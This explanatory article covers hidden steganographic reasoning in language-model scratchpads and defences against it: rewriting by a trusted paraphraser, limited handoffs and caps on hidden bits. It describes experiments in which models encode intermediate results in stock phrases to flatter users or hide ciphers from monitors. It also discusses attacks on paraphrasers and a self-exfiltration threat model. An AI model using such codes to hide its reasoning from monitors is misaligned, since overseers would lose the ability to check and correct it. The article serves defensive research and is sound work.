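# Paraphrasing and information limits as defences against hidden reasoning in scratchpads

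## What is hidden reasoning in a scratchpad?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass. Given a hard question, most leading models write out their working before answering, sometimes using thousands of tokens. This working is the scratchpad, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought. People read scratchpads to see how a model arrived at its answer, and developers such as OpenAI use automated monitors to check them for misbehaviour.

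Hidden reasoning is reasoning whose intermediate results are written in the scratchpad in a form that readers do not recognise. A model might record a partial result by choosing between two synonyms and use that result several sentences later, while a human reader sees an ordinary paragraph. An Alignment Forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), discussed this possibility. Steganography is the practice of hiding information in text or images that look innocent. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) listed hidden reasoning, under the name "encoded reasoning", among the ways a scratchpad might mislead.

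### Why a scratchpad adds computation

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Text enters at the bottom, each layer computes on the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Within one forward pass, information can move up the stack or across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information therefore travels at most L steps in a model with L layers. The network can do an enormous amount of work in parallel, and a longer prompt adds to it, but the number of steps that can each depend on the one before is fixed.

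Writing a token gets around this. The result at the top of the stack becomes a token in the input, so the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with that result available. A hypothetical model with 60 layers has about 60 dependent steps if it answers at once, and up to 60,000 if it first writes a scratchpad of 1,000 tokens. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, express the same contrast as "#layers" against "#layers × #tokens".

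In a shell game, a ball starts under one of five cups, someone rearranges the cups many times, and the player must say where the ball ended up. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) use this game as a test in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a fixed transformer can follow only a limited number of moves internally. To follow more, it has to write down the ball's position as it goes. Small transformers trained by He and colleagues on a closely related problem, multiplying sequences of 8 to 128 elements of a mathematical group, solved it at every length with a scratchpad. When the researchers erased the scratchpad before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

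Ordinary mathematics problems show the same dependence, though less cleanly. Open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters scored 52 to 82 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 and AIME problem sets when He and colleagues erased their scratchpads. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, from 2021, in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers fine-tuned it to answer without intermediate steps.

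How much a scratchpad adds to what a transformer can compute depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer gains very little if the number of scratchpad tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, then under a mild assumption about its design, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result, that a transformer with T scratchpad steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

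None of these proofs requires the scratchpad to be readable. The tokens only have to carry intermediate results forward, and any tokens that do so will work. He and colleagues make this point about their own theorems. A model could therefore use the scratchpad for reasoning that a reader can't see.

The number of layers is a rough measure, since one layer contains many operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead measures the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between two points that a person can interpret. For Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum input length, the authors calculate an upper bound of 11,662 operations, assuming every token is interpretable. If the scratchpad tokens are not interpretable, the bound grows in proportion to their number, reaching roughly 11.7 million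 for 1,000 tokens. They derive this scaling for models that feed internal states back into the network instead of text, but it also applies to text that nobody can decode.

These products are upper limits, and a model reasoning covertly would probably fall far below them. Each layer of the network works on thousands of numbers at once, but the new token from each pass records only a single choice from the vocabulary. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) calls this an information bottleneck. (Later passes can still use the earlier internal states, but only at layers above the ones that produced them.) With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the choice carries at most about 17 bits. If the text must also read as sensible prose about the question, most of those bits are unavailable for hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning could therefore be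 long, but each step would have very little room to store its result.

The number of layers also does not permanently limit what a model can do without writing. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes how this gives them more sequential steps without producing any text. Raschka discusses rumours that OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has a design of this kind. Whatever its design, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that without a scratchpad it succeeds half the time on tasks that probably take a human 15 to 40 minutes. The margin of error is wide because the model nearly exhausted the test suite. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Defences that act on written text do not affect reasoning that a model does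 without writing.

### What hidden reasoning is not

*NEST* (2026) gives two conditions that distinguish hidden reasoning from related phenomena. The model must both conceal and recover the information within a single piece of writing, and the hidden computation must depend on the tokens that carry that information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes concealed content by its effect on readers, with those who can decode it getting more usable information than those who cannot. In a scratchpad, the reader who can decode it is the same model a few tokens later.

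A **hidden message** is information that a model conceals in a text without using it for further computation in that text. For example, a model might already have a number and hide it in a paragraph for another program to find. To do hidden reasoning, the model would have to read back what it concealed, work out the next value, conceal that too, and keep the visible text plausible throughout.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found hidden reasoning much harder for models to learn than hiding messages. Their models learned to hide messages under all three methods they tried: examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). On most tasks, the models learned hidden reasoning only from supervised fine-tuning. This took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide messages, and some models never learned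 it on some tasks. Given examples in the prompt, models typically concealed the first few values of a computation correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. The researchers think the models had worked out those first values internally and only written them down, which counts as hiding a message, not as hidden reasoning.

The exception was when the visible task was repetitive and full of arbitrary choices. Hidden reasoning then appeared under all three methods, so the difficulty of hiding reasoning depends partly on how much freedom the visible text allows. Still, evidence that a model can hide a message is weak evidence that it can reason in secret, and people often confuse the two.

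**Openly illegible text** differs from hidden reasoning in that readers can tell something is wrong, even if they don't know what the text means, and can flag it or refuse to rely on it. For example, Schulz notes in a 2025 roadmap that the scratchpads of OpenAI's o3 model used familiar words in such non-standard ways that they formed a dialect of their own. Researchers use the term "encoded reasoning" inconsistently. Lanham and colleagues, like Roger and Greenblatt, use it for hidden reasoning, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel reserve it for openly illegible text, and Schulz uses it for both in the 2025 roadmap.

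An **unfaithful explanation** is a scratchpad whose stated reasons are not the real cause of the answer. Often such text has no effect on the answer at all. Lanham and colleagues cut scratchpads short at various points and checked whether a 175-billion-parameter model still gave the same answer. The scratchpad changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Where the answer was already determined before the scratchpad was written, the scratchpad stored no intermediate results, so rewording it would not change the answer. With hidden reasoning, the answer does depend on the text, but not on what the text appears to mean. Checking only whether a scratchpad is readable would miss both problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility separately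 from coverage, which is whether the scratchpad contains the reasoning a reader would need.

### The 2023 demonstration

Roger and Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, built a small case in which hidden reasoning could help a model. Each item gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a political question and a short biography of the user. The biography included the user's birth year and whether they had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, but it did not state their politics. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out the election year and then the winner's party. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,000 examples each to give the answer the user would agree with.

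Copies of the model that answered directly agreed with the user 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Other copies learned to begin with one of 18 bland introductory phrases, each standing for one possible intermediate result, and they agreed about 80% of the time. The phrase looks like padding to a reader, but it records the result of the first half of the problem so that the model can use it in the second half.

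To test whether any introduction would have helped, perhaps by giving the network a few more tokens to compute over, Roger and Greenblatt trained a control model to open with a phrase picked at random from the same 18. It did no better than the copies that answered directly, which leaves the information in the choice of phrase as the explanation. Training a model to use the phrases accurately failed in 2 of the 6 runs, and the 80% average includes those runs.

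The experiment shows less than its headline number might suggest, because Roger and Greenblatt devised the code themselves and taught it by example, and it stored a single result, worth about 4 bits. It does not show whether ordinary training would lead a model to invent such a code. They give a reason why it might: training rewards correct answers but can also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because the steps are too long or because reviewers dislike them. A model that wrote "this user is a conservative, so I will agree with conservatives" would be penalised for the sentence but rewarded for the answer. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel set a higher standard, a scratchpad that appears to reason about one topic while working through another. They say that to their knowledge no earlier work had met it, and a code that uses one stock phrase falls far short of it.

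### What overseers stand to lose

The case for reading scratchpads rests on the layers argument. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a task with enough dependent steps forces a transformer to put some of its working into the scratchpad, where a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave. They caution that nothing guarantees people can understand this working. Their confidence in present models comes from the models' training on human writing and their tendency to use words as humans do. Hidden reasoning occurs when a model doesn't use words as humans do but its scratchpad looks as though it does.

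Some safety arguments also rely on the scratchpad to limit what a model can compute unobserved. Schulz's roadmap sketches one for a model that might try to copy itself off its developer's servers: the model cannot do this without its scratchpad, and a monitor would notice if the scratchpad contained the necessary planning. Hidden reasoning leaves the first claim true but makes the second false. Tests with the scratchpad switched off would still show a weak model, and the monitor would still report nothing unusual, but an overseer who had allowed for 60 unseen steps at a time could be facing up to 60,000.

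Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and monitoring would not catch those even if the scratchpad faithfully recorded the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports no evidence of concealed scratchpad reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, although the model could evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

Three defences aim to make hidden reasoning useless without requiring anyone to find the code. Rewriting uses a paraphraser, a separate model that changes the wording of each chunk of the scratchpad but keeps its meaning. The paraphraser is trusted, meaning it is judged too weak to read or preserve hidden information. Limiting the handoff, the text passed to the next reasoning step from earlier ones, leaves fewer places to hide results. A bit limit caps the amount of hidden information that can pass from one chunk to the next, or through the whole scratchpad,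 so that an overseer can ask what a model could still accomplish with that amount.

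## How does rewriting by a separate model work?

Rewriting interrupts the scratchpad while the model is still writing it. For each chunk, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes a chunk, perhaps a paragraph, and the software running it halts generation.
2. The software sends the chunk to the paraphraser, whose weights are frozen, and gets a rewritten version back.
3. The software deletes the original chunk from the reasoning model's context, along with the internal activations that the model cached while writing it.
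4. The software puts the rewritten chunk in the same place, and the reasoning model reads it and carries on from there.

The last rewrite comes just before the model answers, because otherwise a result hidden in the final chunk could still influence the answer. Schulz also allows a simpler version, in which the paraphraser rewrites the whole scratchpad once, before the answer.

Deleting the cached activations matters as much as deleting the words. A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token at each layer, and uses them in later forward passes. If the software replaced the visible text but kept this cache, the model would still be working from the original wording, and only human readers would get the rewrite. The model therefore has to compute a new cache for the rewritten chunk. It can keep the cache for earlier chunks, which already comes from rewritten text.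 Schulz proposes a related measure that changes only the cache. A frozen copy of the model runs in parallel, and the trained model uses the copy's keys and values in place of its own. This leaves the wording unchanged, so it would complement rewriting but not replace it.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses the final step, continuing from a rewrite, for a different purpose. The researchers had a GPT model paraphrase the first half of a scratchpad and placed the result at the start of the target model's scratchpad, so the target model continued as if it had written those words itself. Roger and Greenblatt, by contrast, tested the paraphrasing step on finished answers and proposed applying it at many points in a long scratchpad. They point out that paraphrasing only makes it harder for hidden results to reach the next chunk, and does not make the text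 a more faithful record of the model's reasoning.

The model can still reason covertly within a chunk, so chunk size sets how long it can do so without interruption. If the software rewrites every 100 tokens, the 60-layer model described earlier has up to 6,000 dependent steps at a time instead of 60,000, and it starts each new chunk with only what survived the last rewrite. This favours short chunks, but there are few ways to rephrase a dozen words and almost none to rephrase a lone equation. A paragraph is a reasonable compromise, although scratchpads don't always divide neatly into paragraphs. Models also tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so over a long scratchpad each new chunk is likely to sound more like the paraphraser, and the model may end up working in a style it isn't used to.

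### Why new wording is not enough

A paraphraser that only makes one-to-one substitutions removes no information, because the substitutions can be reversed. Suppose a model writes "therefore" to record a 0 and "so" to record a 1. If the paraphraser always turns "therefore" into "hence" and "so" into "thus", a model that had learned the substitution could still read the bit. Layout can carry information in the same way. If a numbered list means that an equation comes next and a bulleted list means something else, swapping the two kinds of list preserves the signal.

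To destroy the bit, the paraphraser must either standardise or randomise the wording. Standardising means using one form whatever the original said, so that "therefore" and "so" both become "so". Randomising means choosing the form by chance, so that either word becomes "hence" half the time and "thus" half the time. A randomising paraphraser must choose afresh each time, because a fixed table of random substitutions would be another one-to-one code.

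Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a given chunk always gets the same rewrite, and the defence depends entirely on standardising the wording. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Roger and Greenblatt ran their paraphrasers at temperature 1. Even then, some choices are more random than others. If the original wording makes one rendering 95% likely, most of the signal will get through. The model that wrote the scratchpad could also repeat a signal to make up for occasional losses. Real paraphrasers fall somewhere between a reversible substitution and complete removal.

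The paraphraser's instructions affect how it rewrites the text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* compares two prompts. The first, derived from an Anthropic prompt, standardises the writing. It asks for English, plain text, consistent numbered lists and stock phrases, such as "the value of X is Y" for a fact recalled from memory, and it rules out varying the phrasing for style. It also requires every step, including dead ends and tedious ones, to stay in its original order. The second prompt warns that the text may hide information in synonyms, sentence lengths, punctuation or spacing. It tells the paraphraser to choose its own vocabulary, sentence breaks and paragraph breaks, and to reorder material wherever the order carries no meaning.

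With the standardising prompt, a model could still hide information in the number or order of its steps. The freer prompt prevents some of this but gives the paraphraser more chances to make mistakes. The test texts were summaries of loan applications. According to one, while the loan was below the usual high-risk threshold, the applicant's expenses took up 44% of their income. The freer rewrite changed "while" to "since", which turned the contrast into a nonsensical explanation, and omitted the section on the applicant's employment. The published examples show no such errors with the standardising prompt.

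### A worked example

Suppose notebooks cost £5, pens cost £3, and someone bought 12 items for £46. The question is how many were notebooks. A model might write this chunk:

> I'll call the number of notebooks n, which leaves 12 − n pens. Maybe n is 6. That gives 30 + 18 = 48, which is slightly too high. I'll solve it properly instead. 5n + 3(12 − n) = 46, so 2n = 10 and n = 5. I should check this at the end.

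A standardising paraphraser might return:

> Let n be the number of notebooks. The number of pens is 12 − n. Let's try n = 6. The total is 30 + 18 = 48. This is too high. Let's solve the equation. 5n + 3(12 − n) = 46. 2n = 10. n = 5. The result still needs a check at the end.

| Part of the original | In the rewrite | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so" and "Right, properly then" | Gone | They do no work in the argument |
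| "a touch too high" | "This is too high" | The comparison must stay, but its phrasing need not |
| "hence" and "and" between equations | Separate sentences | The model could have picked other connectives |
| The equation, 2n = 10 and n = 5 | Unchanged | Later steps depend on them |
| The failed attempt with n = 6 | Still there | Without it, the model might try 6 again |
| The plan to check the result | Still there | It tells the model what to do next |
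| The letter n and the order of the terms | Unchanged, but could differ | Neither affects the mathematics |

*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) gives a fuller list of what to keep, including facts, numbers, units, comparisons, uncertainty, corrections, rejected branches, conclusions and the intended next action. Its prompt also forbids the rewriting model from adding new facts or improving the solution. The paper shortens AI agents' reasoning histories to save money rather than to prevent hidden reasoning, but a paraphraser used as a defence has to preserve much the same information.

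Roger and Greenblatt give an example of why it is useful to forbid the paraphraser from improving the text. In the original answer to a question about the probability of drawing a king and then a heart from a shuffled pack, the model multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrite corrected the product to 1/208 and changed the final answer to match. (Both answers are wrong, since the correct probability is 1/52.) A paraphraser that corrects arithmetic is doing some of the reasoning itself, and the text no longer shows what the original model worked out. The paraphraser could just as easily introduce a mistake, which the original model would then build on.

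A paraphraser can remove the information hidden in the letter n more easily than the information hidden in the number 6. A free choice among 26 letters can carry up to 4.7 bits, but the paraphraser can always call the first unknown x, and the model will pick up x from the rewritten text. The trial value has 13 possibilities, from 0 to 12, so the choice of 6 can carry up to 3.7 bits. The paraphraser can't substitute 4 without redoing the arithmetic, and it can't leave the attempt out without losing a rejected branch. Because the choice of 6 is part of the content of the reasoning, a faithful rewrite will preserve it.

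### Plain and context-aware rewriting

In plain rewriting, the paraphraser sees only the text and must keep all the information in it, so a model can still hide information in irrelevant details. If a model working on a maths problem remarks that there are 31 pencils on the desk, a plain rewrite will include the number 31 because it is part of the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt also tested context-aware rewriting, in which the paraphraser sees the question too and is told to keep what is relevant to it and ignore the rest, so it should leave out the pencils.

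A paraphraser that knows the question might simply answer it instead of rewriting the text. This would remove the hidden information but also lose the stronger model's reasoning. To test for this, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's solutions to maths questions. GPT-4 then scored how good the working looked, regardless of whether the final answer was correct. The context-aware rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unaided. They also beat solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, which suggests that the paraphraser was using GPT-4's working as well as its answer.

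Relevance is harder to judge in an unfinished scratchpad than in a finished solution, because a remark that looks idle halfway through a problem may turn out to matter. The standardising prompt avoids this judgement by requiring the rewriting model to keep everything, but that means irrelevant details are kept too.

### Choosing a model to trust

Roger and Greenblatt rely on the paraphraser being weaker than the model whose text it rewrites. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote text from GPT-4. They think a weaker model can do this without making the text worse because rewriting a good answer is often easier than producing one.

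A paraphraser as capable as the reasoning model would understand more of the text than a weaker one and could offer better alternatives, but an overseer would need some other reason to believe that it won't pass the code along. A copy of the reasoning model is the worst choice, since it may already know the code. Other models from the same family may be risky too. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, the researchers trained a GPT-4.1 model to write its scratchpad in a cipher, then measured how much of the hidden content other models could recover. Models based on GPT-4.1 recovered more than models based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them read each other's ciphers, but say that stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the result. If the first explanation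 is right, a paraphraser from an unrelated family would be safer.

The paraphraser's weights also have to stay frozen while the reasoning model trains. As Schulz notes, models that learn together could come to share an encoding, and a frozen model can't learn a new one.

In some cases it helps if the paraphraser can read the code. The researchers behind the cipher experiment also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to rewrite scratchpads in which another model tracked a series of coin flips using stand-in words for heads and tails. The paraphraser earned reward when an outside model that did not know the code could use the rewrite as well as the original model could, and lost reward if the original model's answer changed. It learned to replace the stand-in words with "heads" and "tails". A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for helping the outside model, left the stand-in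 words in place in the sample rewrites. Exposing hidden reasoning in this way is more useful to an overseer than erasing it, as an ordinary paraphraser would. But the researchers had planted the code themselves, and it had only two values to convey. It is not clear how to train such a paraphraser against a code that its developers don't already know about.

Roger and Greenblatt also assume that the developer trains the paraphraser last, after fixing the reasoning model's weights. They therefore leave out attacks on the paraphraser, such as instructions in a chunk to copy the text word for word, or unusual formats that it leaves unchanged. Further training could teach the paraphraser to resist these attacks, but they did not do that training, and an off-the-shelf paraphraser would not have had it either.

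### When the paraphraser is too weak

A paraphraser that is trusted because it is weak will fail on some text. Roger and Greenblatt distinguish failures to understand the text from failures to generate a paraphrase.

A paraphraser may not understand a text well enough to tell which of its features are optional. For example, when a program makes two function calls in a row, their order might be essential, or it might be arbitrary and hide one bit of information. Telling which can take deep knowledge of the codebase, so a paraphraser may suspect a code and still leave the calls as they are. Ten calls that could run in any order have about 3.6 million possible arrangements, enough to hide nearly 22 bits. A weak paraphraser also may not know whether an unfamiliar acronym is a real term, which it must keep, or an invented one that carries a message.

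A failure of generation occurs when the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a different version of it. If a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example may hold information, and the paraphraser may be unable to think of another that works as well. A large prime number in cryptographic code is a more extreme case. The choice of a prime 1,000 binary digits long could hold nearly 1,000 bits, and the paraphraser may recognise the danger but be unable to find another prime. A developer could address this by giving the paraphraser access to standard software that generates large primes, but no such software exists for finding new illustrations of abstract ideas.

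Their remedy is to make the reasoning model write text that is easier to rewrite. An evaluator (a separate model or a set of rules) penalises text that is hard to understand or paraphrase. It could mark the model down for using an obscure example instead of a standard one, such as the first on the relevant Wikipedia page, or for using a prime not found in a common cryptographic library. For code, it could enforce style rules that fix most optional choices, such as the order of interchangeable calls.

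An evaluator also helps against obvious codes, which can get past a paraphraser surprisingly often. Suppose a text contains a hidden message of n bits. The model that reads the rewrite can spot such a message a fraction q of the time, and the paraphraser independently spots and removes it equally often. The message gets through when the reader can spot it and the paraphraser misses it, so Roger and Greenblatt estimate that about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. With a 30-bit message and q at one half, that is 7.5 bits per text. A paraphraser weaker than the reader would let more through. An evaluator discourages hidden messages because the model that wrote the text loses reward whenever the evaluator notices something odd.

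In their trial, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored each answer for suspicious strings, meaning ones that did little to answer the question but could carry a message. This was enough to rule out the most blatant scheme. The researchers also tested a version of that scheme in which text was first checked with the evaluator and anything suspicious was replaced with an ordinary answer. This version avoided the penalty but could carry only about 2 bits per answer.

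The remedy works best where a standard choice exists. On an original research problem, an obscure example or an unusual order of steps may be the right choice, and the evaluator would then penalise good work. Schulz warns that, during training, penalising everything that looks suspicious could also teach a model to hide its reasoning in text that looks innocent.

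## How are hidden bits counted and capped?

Rewriting leaves some hidden information in the text, and an overseer needs to know how much. The unit for measuring it is the bit, which comes from information theory.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, so a choice among 8 options conveys 3 bits and a choice among 1,000 conveys almost 10.

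A choice conveys less information on average when some options are more likely than others. Entropy is this average, calculated for options with probabilities p as the sum of p × log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because heads conveys almost no information and tails, though informative, is rare. The entropy of a text measures how unpredictable it is to someone who knows the question and the model's probabilities.

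Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. If M is the message a model hid and M̂ is what a decoder reads back, then

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂),

where H(M) is the entropy of the message and H(M | M̂) is the uncertainty that remains after decoding. Take the model that writes "therefore" for 0 and "so" for 1, each half the time. Suppose the paraphraser gives each word its usual replacement 95% of the time and the other word's replacement 5% of the time. Someone who reads the rewrite still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so 0.71 bits got through. If the paraphraser swaps the replacements a quarter of the time, only 0.19 bits get through, and if it swaps them half the time, none do.

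The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that any code could achieve over it. Capacity is difficult to measure because a test can cover only particular codes.

### Why rewriting cannot add hidden information

A rewriting defence forms a chain:

message (M) → original text (A) → rewritten text (B) → decoded message (M̂)

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, an encoder answers a question while concealing a random string of bits, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. Because the string is random, the decoder can't work it out from the question, so any bits it recovers must have come through the text.

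The data-processing inequality states that information about M can only stay the same or shrink along the chain:

I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; B) ≤ I(M; A).

To prove this, suppose you have both the original and the rewrite. The rewrite adds no information about M, because the paraphraser had only the original to work from, plus random choices unrelated to M. So the pair contains exactly as much information about M as the original alone. The pair also contains at least as much as the rewrite alone, so the rewrite can't contain more than the original. The same argument applies to the decoder.

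Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, use this result in both directions to show that the whole chain can't carry more information than any one of its stages. If the paraphraser passes on 2 bits about its input, no encoder or decoder can get more than 2 bits across.

The inequality counts all the information in a text, whether or not anyone can use it. Encrypting a text can preserve all its information but make it useless to a reader with limited computing power. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* therefore measures usable information, which is how much better a given class of readers can do at a task with the text than without it. Rewriting a text can increase its usable information. The trained paraphraser that replaced stand-in words with "heads" and "tails" added no Shannon information to the text,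 but it let an outside model use the information already there.

Usable information is measured in units of performance, such as percentage points of accuracy, rather than bits. In the coin-flip experiments, one model's scratchpads raised its own accuracy by 52 points. A second model, which knew two of the four code words, gained only 37 points from them, so about 29% of the benefit was hidden from it. In another pairing, the model reading the scratchpads also lacked two code words, but 70% of the benefit was hidden, so counting code words would not have shown the difference between the two pairings.

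The distinction matters for hidden reasoning because an intermediate result follows from the question, so a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing it written down. It helps the model only because the model can't compute it in a single forward pass. Using random messages avoids this complication because it measures how much information a text could carry, regardless of where the information came from.

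### The entropy ceiling

A text can't hide more information than its own entropy. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* with an argument about compression. No lossless method can store random 800-bit messages in fewer than 800 bits on average. If texts with an entropy of 783 bits could carry any such message without error, you could store the message by compressing the text to about 783 bits on average, which would break that limit.

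In 2023 Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, by adding up the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, answers averaged about 783 bits for 1,274 bytes, or about 615 bits per KB. On AQUA-RAT, a set of maths questions, answers were shorter but no more predictable per KB, averaging 521 bits for 807 bytes, or about 646 bits per KB.

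A model could use most of that room if nobody altered the text. Rinberg and colleagues note that existing steganography methods come close to the entropy ceiling when the text arrives unchanged. Watermarks, which are signals built to survive editing, hold far less. The best schemes store about 1 bit per block, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy, so a 783-bit answer has room for about six hidden bits. The comparison is loose, because watermarks must also work with only a short secret key, but it suggests why altering the text is worthwhile. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, rewriting left no more than about 3 hidden bits per KB.

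The 783-bit figure is for ordinary answers. A model hiding something could write less predictable text, which could carry more hidden bits, and an overseer could rule this out only by knowing what ordinary text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that nobody knows this for scratchpads. Collecting a sample of innocent scratchpads requires knowing which ones are innocent, and normal reasoning differs a good deal between models and training methods.

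### Estimating capacity from decoding tests

To measure how much hidden information survives a defence, Roger and Greenblatt hide an n-bit message in each of many answers and record f, the fraction of messages that the decoder recovers in full. They assume that each message either arrives intact or is completely scrambled.

The estimate follows from the definition of mutual information. A random n-bit message has an entropy of n bits. After decoding, two kinds of uncertainty remain. The reader doesn't know whether the decoding succeeded, which is worth H(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits. And if it failed, which happens a fraction 1 − f of the time, the true message could be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1. Subtracting both gives

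C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) × log₂(2ⁿ − 1).

For a 30-bit message that the decoder recovers 5% of the time, H(f) is 0.29 and the last term is 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, so C is about 1.2 bits. For long messages, C is roughly f × n, which gives 1.5 bits here. This approximation is poor for short messages. For a 4-bit message recovered half the time, it gives 2 bits, but C is 1.05. C equals n if the decoder always succeeds and zero if it only guesses.

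The weakness is the assumption that a failed decoding recovers nothing. A decoder that gets 29 of the 30 bits right counts as a complete failure. Three hypothetical codes show how much this can matter:

| How a 30-bit message arrives | Recovered whole (f) | Estimate C | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact 5% of the time, otherwise scrambled | 5% | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Each bit independently right 90% of the time | 4.2% | 1.0 bits | 15.9 bits |
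| 28 bits always right, the other 2 guessed | 25% | 6.7 bits | 28 bits |

For a given f, C is the lowest value the mutual information can take. Rinberg and colleagues use the same expression in a proof to give the least information that must have passed through a channel for a receiver to make so few errors. This is a drawback in a safety measure, because an overseer wants to know the most information that could have got through.

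Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that the estimate is too low and tried two alternatives. One treats each bit as a separate channel. It does badly on all-or-nothing codes, and would give only about 0.05 bits for the code in the table's top row. The other also gives credit for messages with a few wrong bits. It produced the highest figures, mostly because of overfitting. For 256 random 30-bit messages, its estimate was 0.1 bits when the true figure was zero. Their results on the maths questions changed little with the method, so partial recovery was probably not a large factor for the codes they tested, though it could be for others.

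Sample size also limits what a test can show. If a decoder fails on all 256 answers, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). For a 30-bit message, that rate would mean about a quarter of a bit per answer. This small amount would add up over a scratchpad of hundreds of chunks.

### Permitting fewer outputs

Tests cover only the codes that somebody tried. To limit how much any code can carry, an overseer can restrict what the model can write. If only N different texts are possible, a reader can distinguish at most N cases, so the text carries at most log₂ N bits. This limit applies to hidden reasoning as well as hidden messages, however capable the model is.

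Harmsen and Pearlman prove the equivalent result for long sequences that must get past a detector. Capacity per symbol is at most the logarithm of the number of permitted sequences, divided by the sequence length, and it equals this limit when nothing alters the text on the way. They also prove that permitting fewer sequences never increases capacity.

Because the cap is the logarithm of the number of permitted texts, rejecting texts lowers it very slowly. Harmsen and Pearlman give the example of a detector that rejects any string of binary digits with more ones than zeros. It rejects half of all 101-digit strings, but this lowers the cap only from 101 bits to 100. A monitor that rejected 99.9% of all possible texts would lower the cap by about 10 bits. To lower it from 783 bits to 3, an overseer would have to permit only 8 texts out of 2⁷⁸³, which no monitor that looks for suspicious passages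 will do.

A fixed format caps hidden bits by limiting what the model is allowed to write. Suppose each step may pass on only a whole number from 0 to 999 and one of four labels, "continue", "backtrack", "unsure" or "finished". There are 4,000 possible outputs, so the step passes on at most 12 bits, including the honest result. The format must also allow only one way to write each value. If the model can write 7 as "7", "07" or "7.0", the choice can carry another 1.6 bits, so the software should read the value and print it in a standard form. A limit on the length of a handoff also caps the bits by restricting the number of possible outputs.

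A standardising paraphraser doesn't provide a useful cap of this kind, because a language model could return an enormous number of texts. Randomising reduces the mutual information but not the number of possible texts, so a count of permitted outputs won't reflect its effect.

The order of defences also matters. Two detectors in a row are at least as strict as either alone, but Harmsen and Pearlman show that altering the signal between them can increase capacity. In their example, one detector rejects signals with a positive average and the next rejects those with a negative average, so almost nothing passes both. But if a step between them flips the sign, everything that passes the first also passes the second. A paraphraser between two monitors could have a milder version of this effect by rewording text that the second monitor would have caught.

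### Less random sampling

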